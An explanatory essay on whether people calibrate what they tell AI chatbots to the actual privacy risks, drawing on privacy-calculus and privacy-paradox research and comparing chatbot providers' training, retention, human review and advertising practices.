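# Do users calibrate what they disclose to AI assistants to the actual risks?

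## What does it mean for disclosure to match the risk?

People now bring AI chatbots such as ChatGPT matters they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a close friend, and the answers tend to improve as they say more. But every message also goes to the company that runs the service. That company's data practices determine how long it stores conversations, whether it trains models on them, whether its staff read them, and whether it shares them with advertisers or anyone else. If people take these practices into account, they reveal less to a riskier service than to a safer one. Their disclosure is then at least roughly calibrated, meaning that it follows the actual risk in direction and amount.

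Health questions are a good starting case because they are common. 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health or medical reason, and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

Suppose a woman tells a consumer chatbot that she has blacked out twice this month, takes an antidepressant and drives a school bus. Every detail helps the chatbot answer, because the drug may be the cause and her job makes the blackouts a reason to stop driving today. But she could lose that job if the same details reached her employer. To decide well whether to share them, she would need to know how much better the chatbot's answer is than what she could get elsewhere, whether the company keeps the message and under what name, who could obtain it (lawfully or through a leak), and what those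 people would do with it. She may have a rough idea of the answer's value, but she is mostly guessing about the rest. She also cannot assume that the chatbot is bound by the same rules as her doctor, because such tools fall outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*).

### The basic terms

Self-disclosure means revealing information about oneself, on purpose or in passing. The bus driver mentions her medication on purpose. A man who pastes in a letter to his landlord and asks the assistant to make it firmer reveals a rent dispute in passing, perhaps without noticing.

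Some disclosures can hurt more than others, and the law usually sorts them by type. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data on health, sex life, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and a few other subjects unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. People commonly call this sensitive information. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls the approach a dead end. He argues that the categories have blurry edges and that machine learning can infer the listed facts from unlisted ones, so nearly all personal data could end up counting as sensitive. He would base the law on harm and risk instead. The bus driver's case supports him because her occupation is not on the list, yet it is what makes her blackouts so risky to reveal.

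Information is personally identifiable (PII) if someone can tell whom it is about. The glossary entry *personally identifiable information* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers details that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other information. The federal definition in *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* requires agencies to assess the risk of identification case by case, so a fixed list won't work here either. Mentioning a blackout reveals something sensitive but doesn't identify anyone. But a woman who says she is 41 and drives a school bus in a named small town may be as easy to find as if she had given her name.

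The privacy calculus is the theory that people disclose when the benefits they expect outweigh the risks they perceive. It dates from the 1970s. *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (Dinev and Hart, 2006) applied it to the internet, fitting a model to answers from 369 people about giving personal details to websites. Privacy concern held people back, but trust in the internet and interest in what it offered could outweigh the risks they perceived. People can weigh benefits and risks correctly and still decide badly if their estimates of them are wrong. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies of the privacy calculus, reports the common criticism that users often lack the information the weighing requires, and may not even know that a company is collecting their data. Evidence that people weigh perceived risks therefore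 doesn't show that their disclosure matches the actual risks.

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between the privacy concern people express and what they disclose. How large the gap is, and whether it is really a paradox, are questions for the research on earlier online services. A gap alone doesn't show that anyone is irrational, since the bus driver may be worried about her privacy and still be right to ask.

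Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, starts from somewhere else. On this theory a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies those norms with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
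- the type of information
- the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal compulsion

When the bus driver tells her doctor about the blackouts, she is both the subject and the sender, the information type is a symptom, the recipient is a physician, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. When she tells a chatbot, the recipient becomes a company and the principle becomes whatever the terms of service allow. The other three parameters stay the same, which may be why the two conversations can feel alike. Nissenbaum wants all five parameters stated because people interpret incomplete descriptions differently. She is also increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a sixth parameter for how the information is used, partly because one company can get another's data by buying that company.

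Whether a flow of information is acceptable is a separate question from whether it is safe. If an employee of the chatbot company reads the driver's message out of curiosity and tells nobody, the employee breaks a norm but does the driver almost no harm. Nissenbaum also accepts that doctors may give a patient's information to public health officials, even against the patient's interests, if this helps contain a disease. Calibration concerns risk, but contextual integrity is still useful because it spells out what a person would have to know about a flow before estimating its risk.

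### The comparison in numbers

The calculus becomes a standard for good decisions once actual quantities replace perceived ones. A person should disclose when

$$B > \sum_i p_i c_i$$

Here $B$ is the expected benefit of disclosing, compared with the next best option. Each $i$ is a possible harm, $p_i$ is the probability that the disclosure causes it, and $c_i$ is how bad it would be for the person. The sum on the right is the expected harm. It includes only the risk that disclosure adds, so if the employer would have heard about the blackouts anyway, the harm from the employer knowing doesn't count.

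Suppose the bus driver can ask either of two services, A and B, the same question and get an equally good answer. The answer is worth 40 dollars to her. Her employer could learn of the blackouts, or a leak could expose the conversation to people she knows. Each harm is ten times as likely with Service B. All the numbers are invented.

| Harm | Cost if it happens | Chance at A | Expected cost at A | Chance at B | Expected cost at B |
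|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer learns | 20,000 dollars | 1 in 4,000 | 5 dollars | 1 in 400 | 50 dollars |
| Leak to acquaintances | 1,000 dollars | 1 in 200 | 5 dollars | 1 in 20 | 50 dollars |
| Total | | | 10 dollars | | 100 dollars |

A calibrated user asks Service A this question, where she expects to gain 30 dollars, but not Service B, where she would expect to lose 60. A user who believes the two services are equally safe will treat them the same way and make the wrong choice about one of them.

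She can also ask while disclosing only some of the details. Suppose that leaving out her age and job cuts both chances at Service B by four fifths and lowers the value of the answer from 40 dollars to 30. The expected cost falls to 20 dollars, less than the answer is worth, so the question is worth asking without those details. Much real calibration would presumably look like this, with people still asking but leaving out a detail or making it vaguer.

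Users can disclose too little as well as too much. A user who avoids Service A out of general unease about chatbots forgoes 30 dollars of expected value, which is as real a loss as the one from telling Service B too much. Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, told Benton that AI answers go wrong when patients leave out context. A driver who hides her medication may get a reassuring answer that is wrong for her, and one who hides her job may never get the advice to stop driving, which also endangers the children on the bus. Nissenbaum makes a similar argument about medicine. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or avoid care, which puts other people's health at risk as well as their own. She sees no presumption in favour of withholding information. Some users may tell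 no one if they don't tell a chatbot, since Pew Research Center found that 18% of US adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

### Three tests of calibration

The formula yields three questions to put to any evidence about what people disclose.

- **Direction:** does disclosure fall where risk is higher?
- **Level:** is the overall amount of disclosure right, given the benefits and the expected costs?
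- **Response:** does disclosure change when the risk changes?

Users can pass the test of direction and still fail the test of response. Suppose users of a privacy-focused service reveal more than users of a careless one. They pass on direction, whether they reveal more because they checked the service's practices or because people who seek out such services differ in other ways. If the careless service then starts selling conversations and its users disclose exactly as they did before, those users fail on response.

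Researchers can test both without knowing any probabilities, as long as they can rank the risks. For example, if two services are identical except that one deletes conversations after a day and the other keeps them indefinitely, the second exposes its users to more risk. An experimenter can assign people to one or the other and compare what they reveal.

The level test requires actual numbers, which mostly nobody has. No public record shows how often someone has lost a job because of a chatbot conversation. The harm also varies from person to person, and only the user can say what an answer is worth. Suppose the bus driver knows only that her employer's chance of finding out is between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400, and is equally unsure about a leak. Her expected cost is then between 10 and 100 dollars. If the benefit is 40 dollars, she cannot tell whether to ask, though she still knows that a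 service with a tenth of the risk is the better choice.

The exception is details that add nothing to the answer, such as an insurance number pasted in along with a symptom. Sharing them has no benefit, so any risk makes it excessive. Researchers can therefore measure oversharing when it means disclosing more than the task needs. The term also commonly means disclosing more than the person would if they knew the risk. This is again hard to measure because the probabilities of harm are unknown, but an experimenter can tell people about a service's practices and see whether they then disclose less.

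Even the testable questions can mislead, because calibrated people do not always act differently when the risk differs. The driver would have reason to ask both services if the answer were worth 150 dollars to her, and neither if it were worth 5. Only people whose benefit falls between the two expected costs have reason to treat the services differently. If perfectly calibrated users had the same expected costs as the driver and benefits spread evenly from 0 to 200 dollars, 95% would ask Service A and 50% would ask Service B, so a tenfold difference in risk would roughly halve the number of people asking. With benefits spread from 0 to 2,000 dollars, the shares would be 99.5% and 95%, a difference that a small study could easily miss. A weak response to risk is therefore evidence against calibration only to the extent that the difference in risk was large compared with what people stood to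 gain.

### What studies actually measure

Most of the evidence on these tests is indirect. Privacy studies measure at least four different things, and summaries often conflate them.

**Concern** is how worried people say they are. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among those who had shared such information, 65% were concerned. Worry may keep some people from sharing, or sharing without mishap may make people worry less, and a single poll cannot separate these explanations. Because concern can be very general, Kokolakis (2017), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, distinguishes it from a person's attitude to a specific act. Many studies of the privacy paradox ignore this distinction.

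**Judged acceptability** is whether people find a given flow of information appropriate. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, measured it with a vignette experiment, in which people judge short scenarios whose details the researchers vary at random. Each of 300 US ChatGPT users read 30 scenarios in which someone received their conversations, and rated separately whether the use was appropriate and whether it would concern them. Both ratings are about what happens to the words afterwards, so they don't show what the person would have typed. In the same study, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, while 47% reported having discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% personal finances. On the formula above, people can regard a conversation as sensitive and still have good reason to have it, so these figures need not show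 the disconnect between concern and behaviour that Tran and colleagues describe.

**Intention** is what people say they would reveal. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and consulting a chatbot about it. Willingness to share personal information averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. It rose with perceived benefits about two and a half times as steeply as it fell with perceived risks (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and −0.18). That fits the privacy calculus but is little evidence about calibration, because the scenarios did not vary the chatbot's data practices, so the actual risk from them never changed. The sensitivity of the condition did vary, and plausibly the harm from exposure with it, yet willingness to disclose hardly changed. This could be a failure on direction,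 but people with a stigmatised condition may also have more to gain from asking a machine, which would offset the greater potential harm.

**Observed disclosure** is what people actually type, as recorded in an experiment or in conversation logs. Calibration is about this behaviour, but it is harder to measure than intention. Of the 119 studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed, 32 examined disclosure behaviour and 71 examined intention or willingness to disclose. They cite an earlier estimate that intention explains only 28% of the variance in behaviour (a correlation of about 0.53). Some studies also rely on people's own reports of what they have disclosed. KFF, for example, found that 41% of people who use AI for health information said they had uploaded something like a test result or a doctor's note. Such reports are closer to behaviour than intentions are, but people forget what they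 have typed and cannot report what they unknowingly disclosed.

People seem to be more cautious when they imagine disclosing something than when they actually do it. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which privacy concern had a stronger negative association with the intention to disclose than with disclosure itself. If people in an experiment say they would tell a riskier chatbot less, they may therefore be overstating how much they would hold back in use. This bias is less likely to explain a result in which people don't say they would tell the riskier chatbot less.

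## What did earlier research find about privacy concern and behaviour online?

Long before chatbots existed, people gave websites their names, addresses and shopping habits, often while telling pollsters that they worried about privacy. Most researchers who studied this compared what people disclosed with how worried they said they were. To measure calibration, disclosure has to be compared with the actual risk. Someone who worries constantly and tells a safe website nothing is consistent but badly calibrated. A few experiments did change the risk itself or the cues to it, and these come closest to the tests of direction and response.

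### Weighing benefits against risks

Culnan and Armstrong (1999), in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, studied when customers will let a company use their information to build profiles of them. They reasoned that because customers deal with strangers at the company and cannot control what those strangers do with their data, they would rely on the company's procedures instead, and that fair procedures would make them willing to disclose. The findings supported this. When customers were told explicitly that a company followed fair information practices (roughly, telling people what it collects and giving them some say over its use), those who accepted profiling no longer differed in their level of privacy concern from those who refused.

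That could be good calibration, since fair procedures do lower the risk if the company follows them. But the customers were reacting to a statement about procedures, and they would presumably have reacted the same way if the company had ignored those procedures.

Dinev and Hart then combined more of the influences on disclosure in one model. In *Internet Privacy Concerns and Social Awareness as Determinants of Intention to Transact* (2005), they surveyed 422 people and found that internet literacy and social awareness were related both to privacy concern and to the intention to do business online. *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, published a year later, also measured an intention, that of providing the personal information an online transaction requires.

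These surveys measure only perceived risk, and they leave the direction of cause uncertain. Dinev and Hart used structural equation models, which check whether a proposed network of causes is compatible with the correlations among people's answers. People may come to trust the internet because they regularly shop online, and this would produce much the same correlations as trust that leads to shopping.

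### The case for a paradox

If people weigh risks as the calculus describes, those who worry more should disclose less, other things being equal. Several early experiments did not find this. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reviews shopping simulations in which people with high and low privacy concern gave away the same amount of personal information. Cofone also describes an experiment by Acquisti and Grossklags in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public.

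*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* traces the term "privacy paradox" to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg, Horne and Horne in 2007. Norberg and colleagues found that people disclosed more than they had intended to. This gap between intention and behaviour is harder to explain away than the one in the loyalty card experiment, because an intention concerns a particular disclosure.

Other evidence comes from the low prices people put on their data. Carrascal and colleagues, whom *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* also cites, found that internet users valued their browsing history at about 7 euros, the price of a Big Mac meal. In a field experiment that Cofone reviews, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch let people buy from either of two stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. Buyers tended to choose the cheaper store even if it collected more data. When the prices were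 equal, they showed no preference. The equal-price result is more troubling for calibration, because buyers had nothing to gain from the more intrusive store. Even a tiny extra risk should have led them to choose the other one, unless they overlooked the difference or thought it harmless.

The best-known field evidence comes from a project that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2014 to get its undergraduates to experiment with Bitcoin. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2017) reports an experiment built into that project. The researchers offered some students free pizza in exchange for friends' contact details, and the share who protected their friends' privacy fell sharply. Thousands of students also had to choose a digital wallet, the software that holds bitcoins. The researchers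 listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about the privacy trade-offs did not make students any less likely to go against those preferences. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take even very small actions to preserve their privacy.

The pizza result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the student got the pizza while her friends bore almost all of whatever risk there was. The wallets are better evidence, because the students' choices affected their own privacy. If an option's place in a list changes how many students choose it, at least some of them are not choosing based on its data practices. The design of cookie banners has a similar effect. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomised banner design, found that putting an option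 behind extra clicks strongly shifted users towards easier options.

### Does a choice reveal what privacy is worth?

Solove considers the privacy paradox an illusion. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), as Cofone summarises it, he argues that researchers have failed to distinguish particular decisions from general attitudes. A woman who gives a shop her address for a loyalty card has decided that the discount is worth giving that shop her address. It doesn't follow that she would sell her medical file cheaply, or that she thinks the law should protect addresses less.

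This seems right as a reply to anyone who sees people disclose personal information for little in return and concludes that they don't care about privacy. It is less useful for judging calibration, because a decision can be specific to its context and still rest on a bad estimate of the risk.

People's valuations of privacy are also too unstable for one choice to reveal much. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2010), in *What is privacy worth?*, found that people valued the privacy of their data very differently depending on the order of the options and on whether they started out with that privacy. Cofone reports from the published version that participants chose between a 10-dollar gift card and a less private one worth 12 dollars. The share who took the 12-dollar card was 57.8% when it was listed second and 73.3% when it was listed first. People also wanted more than five times as much money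 to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, while the typical ratio for other goods is just under three. This is a problem for the level test, which depends on people saying how bad each harm would be, because they may have no settled answer.

Some privacy choices do follow the risk. Cofone reports that when search engines display privacy information next to their results, people prefer websites with stronger protections, especially for purchases that involve sensitive information. Tsai and colleagues found that shoppers would pay more to buy from a retailer that protected their privacy, provided that its policy was easy to see. The MIT students, however, did not become more consistent when they learned more. A plausible reason for the difference is that a label next to each shop makes comparison easy, whereas people who read an explanation of trade-offs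 have to make the comparison themselves.

In 2017 Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar pooled 166 studies with 75,269 participants from 34 countries. They found that people with more privacy concern used fewer online services, did more to protect their privacy and disclosed less, although concern did not predict whether they used social media. However, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) note in *Strangers on a Plane* that the few studies to check found that scales of privacy concern predict actual disclosure weakly at best.

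Even a weak link between privacy concern and behaviour refutes the claim that concern makes no difference. However strong the link is, showing that people calibrate what they disclose would also require evidence that their concern follows the actual risk.

### When worry does not follow the risk

John and colleagues argue that people are unsure how much their privacy matters to them and therefore rely on cues in the situation, many of which have little to do with the danger. In their first experiment, 890 visitors to the New York Times website took a survey called "Test Your Ethics", and 88% gave an email address. The danger was the same for everyone, but the wording of the questions differed. Some participants had to say directly whether they had done each of 16 things. The others rated how unethical each act was, using one scale if they had ever done it and another if they had not, so that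 the admission seemed almost an afterthought.

The indirect version drew more admissions to the nine intrusive items. For example, 21.7% admitted cheating on their taxes, compared with 12.9% of those asked directly, and 41.3% rather than 28.9% admitted lying about their income. For the seven tame items, the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra admissions could be slips by people who answered on the wrong scale. But slips are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because about 17% of the people who would otherwise have said no would have had to slip on the income question, compared with under 4% on the question about false insurance claims.

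The other three experiments suggest worse calibration. John and colleagues put their questions on websites that looked either professional or unprofessional. Unprofessional-looking sites are less likely to protect privacy, so their design is a rough sign of risk. Participants nonetheless admitted to more on the unprofessional site. When the researchers asked other people only to judge the sites' security, they rated the unprofessional one as more dangerous. People could apparently recognise the riskier site when they were thinking about security, but still disclosed more on it when they were thinking about something else.

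Two further results support this explanation. The look of the site changed how sensitive people judged the questions to be. Its effect on admissions disappeared when participants first had to spot phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords and similar information), a task that brought privacy to mind. The researchers ran all the sites themselves, so the actual danger presumably didn't differ. The experiments show that people responded to a sign of danger in the wrong direction, but not whether they said too much overall.

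Reassurance can also make people more guarded. John and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who were promised confidentiality were less willing to complete a questionnaire than people who were promised nothing. That seems to conflict with Culnan and Armstrong, whose customers relaxed when they heard about fair procedures. Both results make sense if a promise calms people who are already worried but alarms people who had not been thinking about privacy.

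Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), varied the stated risk. They invited students to join a new campus networking site and gave them 40 optional questions, whose answers would form a profile visible to the university community. They told 67 students that the site would publish every profile, and another 65 that it would publish a randomly chosen half. The second group faced half the risk but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, against 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues attribute this to control. In their view, students who knew that their profile would appear felt that they were deciding what to release, and random selection weakened that feeling.

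If the benefits and harms both come from publishing the profile, the lottery halved the expected value of both, so a student weighing them should have answered the same questions as before. Students might still have put in less effort, because a profile that may never appear is less worth filling in. Brandimarte and colleagues checked for this by counting the words in answers to open-ended questions, and found no significant difference between the groups. It is harder to rule out that mentioning a lottery made students think about publication, much as the phishing task made people think about privacy. That would still be a failure of calibration, but control would not be the cause.

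A second study, with 200 students, also varied who could see the profiles. Students held back more on intrusive questions when faculty could read their profiles as well as other students, which is the right direction. But they did so mainly when publication was uncertain. When it was certain, the larger audience made much less difference. (Brandimarte and colleagues call that smaller difference barely significant, with p = 0.052. The test statistic they print, t = 0.864, would give a p of about 0.39, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

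The students in this study also reported how concerned they were, and their concern matched their behaviour, so the study shows no privacy paradox. But neither concern nor behaviour followed the risk. The students worried more about a profile that might never appear, and that only students could see, than about one that would certainly appear and that faculty could read too. Resolving the debate over the paradox therefore cannot settle whether people are calibrated.

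In a third study, Brandimarte and colleagues gave people more control over the release of their information and access to it, but not over how others used it. People with more control again disclosed more. The researchers compare this to seat belts, which save fewer lives than their engineering would suggest because drivers who feel protected take more risks. Similarly, a privacy setting that slightly reduces risk could leave people more exposed if they respond by revealing much more.

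### Uncertainty and resignation

Cofone explains careless-looking disclosure more charitably, as a sensible response to how little people know. On this view they face structural uncertainty, meaning that they cannot find out what companies will do with their data or what harm will follow. The main rival explanation is temptation, in which people know the risk well enough but give in to an immediate reward. Someone who expects to be tempted should be willing to give something up to commit herself in advance, whereas someone who lacks information should be willing to do so to delay the decision until she has more.

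In an experiment, Cofone offered 357 people in the United States a choice between two Starbucks vouchers, worth 7 dollars if a promotional website published their name and favourite drink or 5 dollars if it did not. They could also wait a week, learn more about the website and then choose. Both vouchers lost a dollar in value if people in one group waited, or if people in another group chose immediately.

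| Group | Chose privacy now | Chose publication now | Chose to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs a dollar (118) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding now costs a dollar (120) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Charging participants for deciding immediately raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging them for waiting lowered it by only 7 points. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, so uncertainty is the main driver.

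The data don't support this very strongly. Only 22% chose to wait when it was free, so charging for it could have lowered that share by at most 22 points. And when deciding immediately cost a dollar, someone who only wanted the extra dollar would also have waited. A cleaner comparison is between the people who gave up money for each option. Of these groups, 14.4% paid to keep their choice open and 10% paid to lock in privacy, but with groups of this size a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. Cofone acknowledges that the numbers for this comparison are small. The information at stake was also deliberately harmless, whereas the theory is about harms that people cannot foresee.

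Surveys give the uncertainty account better support. Cofone cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of US adults said they understand little or nothing about what companies do with their personal data. If people do understand this little, many disclosures that look careless may be reasonable given what the person knew, but they are still not calibrated to the actual risk because they follow a guess about it.

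The theory of privacy resignation holds that people give in and share their data because they believe holding back would make no difference. In another Pew survey, from 2019, 81% of respondents believed that the risks of companies collecting their data outweighed the benefits. If people acted on that belief as the privacy calculus describes, most of them would refuse. Resignation would explain why they don't. If people expect the company to get the information anyway, refusing would mean losing the service without protecting their data.

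In the formula's terms, resigned people think that disclosure adds almost no risk. Sometimes they are right. The bus driver's address is probably in several databases already, so typing it once more may change little. But if she has told nobody about her blackouts, the chatbot company can learn of them only from her. Resigned people misjudge the risk when they treat facts that companies don't have as if companies already had them.

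Some chatbot users show signs of resignation. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, programs such as Replika that act as a friend or partner. Many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company could do with their data, but they still did not tell the chatbots everything. One participant shared secrets about relationships and sex, which they called "medium range", but kept back the deepest ones. A fully resigned user would have no privacy reason to hold anything back from the company, so these users were at most partly resigned. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is.

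### What these accounts predict for chatbots

Weighing, bias and resignation lead to different expectations about what happens when something about a chatbot changes.

| Change | If users weigh risks | If cues bias them | If they are resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn that the data practices are worse | They disclose less, starting with details that add little to the answer | Little change, unless the news makes them think about privacy | Little change, because they expect the worst from every provider |
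| The chatbot becomes more casual or friendly, with the same data practices | No change, unless they take the manner as evidence about the company | They disclose more | Little change |
| The provider adds a control that barely lowers the risk | Little change | They disclose more | Little change, and many never use it |

Under the weighing account, users must know about a provider's practices to respond to them. If a provider quietly starts keeping conversations for longer and nobody changes what they type, this is not evidence against weighing. Users must also know about the law. Those who weigh risks should disclose less when they learn that their words will go to a country with weaker legal protection. Brandimarte later co-authored a 2024 experiment on server location.

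If users do learn of worse practices and disclose just as much, they may be resigned, they may not have been thinking about privacy when they typed, or they may value the answer so much that the extra risk doesn't matter to them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by reminding users about privacy before they type, which should most affect those who had not been thinking about it. Offering an equally good chatbot with credibly better practices should most affect those who thought they had no alternative.

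Studies of chatbots also need to compare different levels of risk. Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, argue that the paradox holds strongly for chatbots because they are useful, easy to talk to and human-like enough that users put short-term benefits first. In their experiment, 41 people, mostly university students and staff, answered a chatbot's questions about a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine. Even participants who knew about privacy risks did not consistently protect themselves. But the researchers had promised everyone that the conversations would stay on local machines, that no outside AI company would see them and that they would be anonymised. The weighing account predicts that people will relax after a credible promise like this. To tell whether participants were calibrated or careless, the researchers would have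 needed a second group talking to the same chatbot without the promise.

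## What can happen to the words typed into a chatbot?

Ive and colleagues could promise their participants that no outside AI company would see what they typed. Providers of ordinary consumer chatbots cannot promise this, because every message goes to their servers. What happens to a message there depends on the provider, the plan and the user's settings. A judge, the police or a thief may also later affect what happens to it.

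Two studies compare what providers allow themselves to do with users' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek as of February 2026. It also covers help pages and settings screens, where companies often put the most important details. Because both studies rely on what companies publish, they can establish that a company reserves the right to let its staff read conversations, but not how many the staff actually read.

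### Inside the company

Suppose the bus driver asks the free version of ChatGPT about her blackouts. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), her account holds her name, contact details and date of birth, and the company also logs her IP address, device and rough location. OpenAI can therefore identify her even if she types nothing that identifies her. Leaving her name out of the message protects her only from someone who sees the text without the account record.

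ChatGPT may also save facts from the conversation as memories and use them in later ones. If she asks about cold remedies a month later, the answer may take her antidepressant into account. Memory is useful in this way, but it also gathers scattered remarks into a profile. OpenAI lists deleting memories separately from deleting conversations, so she may have to do both to remove a fact.

Software checks conversations for misuse and danger. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms. According to Christakis, Anthropic uses specially trained versions of Claude to screen conversations as they happen, and another system to summarise what each account has been doing. Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the score the software gave it for up to seven.

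People also read some conversations. All five companies in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to let staff read them for purposes such as investigating misuse or improving the model. Only Google bluntly tells users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google and Anthropic disconnect a chat from the user's account before a reviewer reads it, but the text can still identify the user, as the bus driver's would if she named her town. Google keeps a separate copy of reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

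Users typically cannot find out whether anyone has read a particular conversation. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even if the allegation is true, the chance that someone reads any given conversation could be small. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

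### Training

King and colleagues found that all six US developers appear to train their models on users' chats by default, and that some offer no way to opt out. Four of the six appear to include children's chats. Anthropic adopted this default in September 2025. Before then, it trained on consumer chats only if users submitted feedback, and some people chose Claude for that reason. Those who overlooked the new setting then faced more risk than they had agreed to. The test of response is about this kind of change.

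Opting out of training does less than many users would expect. It covers only new conversations, because a company can't reliably remove text from a model already trained on it. Companies may also keep using conversations to train their safety systems. With ChatGPT and Grok, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the company can train on the whole conversation. The table shows what Christakis found in February 2026, except for OpenAI's deletion rule, which is as of September.

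| Service | Training by default | What opting out costs | How long copies can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on free and paid consumer plans | Nothing | Up to 30 days after deletion, or longer for safety or legal reasons |
| Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Saved chat history | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read the chat |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Nothing | Up to 30 days after deletion, or 2 years if flagged |
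| Grok | Yes | Nothing | About 30 days after deletion, or longer for safety or legal reasons |
| DeepSeek | Its policy allows training, but the default is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The usual worry about training is that a model will repeat one user's words to another. Christakis describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book, so commercial models can memorise long passages. But a famous novel is easier to extract than a private message, because many copies are online and the researchers could prompt the model with text they already knew. A stranger trying to extract the bus driver's message wouldn't know how it begins, and it would normally appear only once in the training data. Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing someone's private chats in this way.

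For most people, the training switch probably matters less than how long the company keeps readable text and who can access it. Claude is a partial exception because its switch also controls how long data is kept. Anthropic may keep data for up to five years if training is on and 30 days if it is off, although deleting a conversation overrides the longer period.

### Advertising and outside companies

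OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on the Free and low-priced Go plans. The ads reached 31 European countries in August, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

ChatGPT chooses ads partly based on the current conversation. When personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and memories, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Christakis found that personalisation was on by default in the US test. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ads are based on the current conversation and not on past ones. That matches OpenAI's account of what happens when personalisation is off or unavailable, as it initially was in the European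 Economic Area. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), personalised ads require the user's consent.

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never the conversations. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics, so the bus driver should not see one under her question about blackouts. This rule covers where ads appear, but OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether a health conversation can influence the ads someone sees later, while discussing something else.

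A click can still reveal what a user was discussing, because advertisers can suggest contexts for their ads. A company that aims an ad at people asking about budgeting can guess that visitors who clicked it were discussing that topic. OpenAI's privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was also the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). OpenAI uses the information it shares with these partners to promote its own products elsewhere, and describes it as limited.

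Most of this is less dangerous to the bus driver than her employer finding out. The larger effect may be indirect, since a company that earns money from knowing its users has a reason to keep more data for longer. In early 2026 Google denied having plans for ads in Gemini, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them but left itself room to reconsider. OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about such statements, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" less than two years before the company did it.

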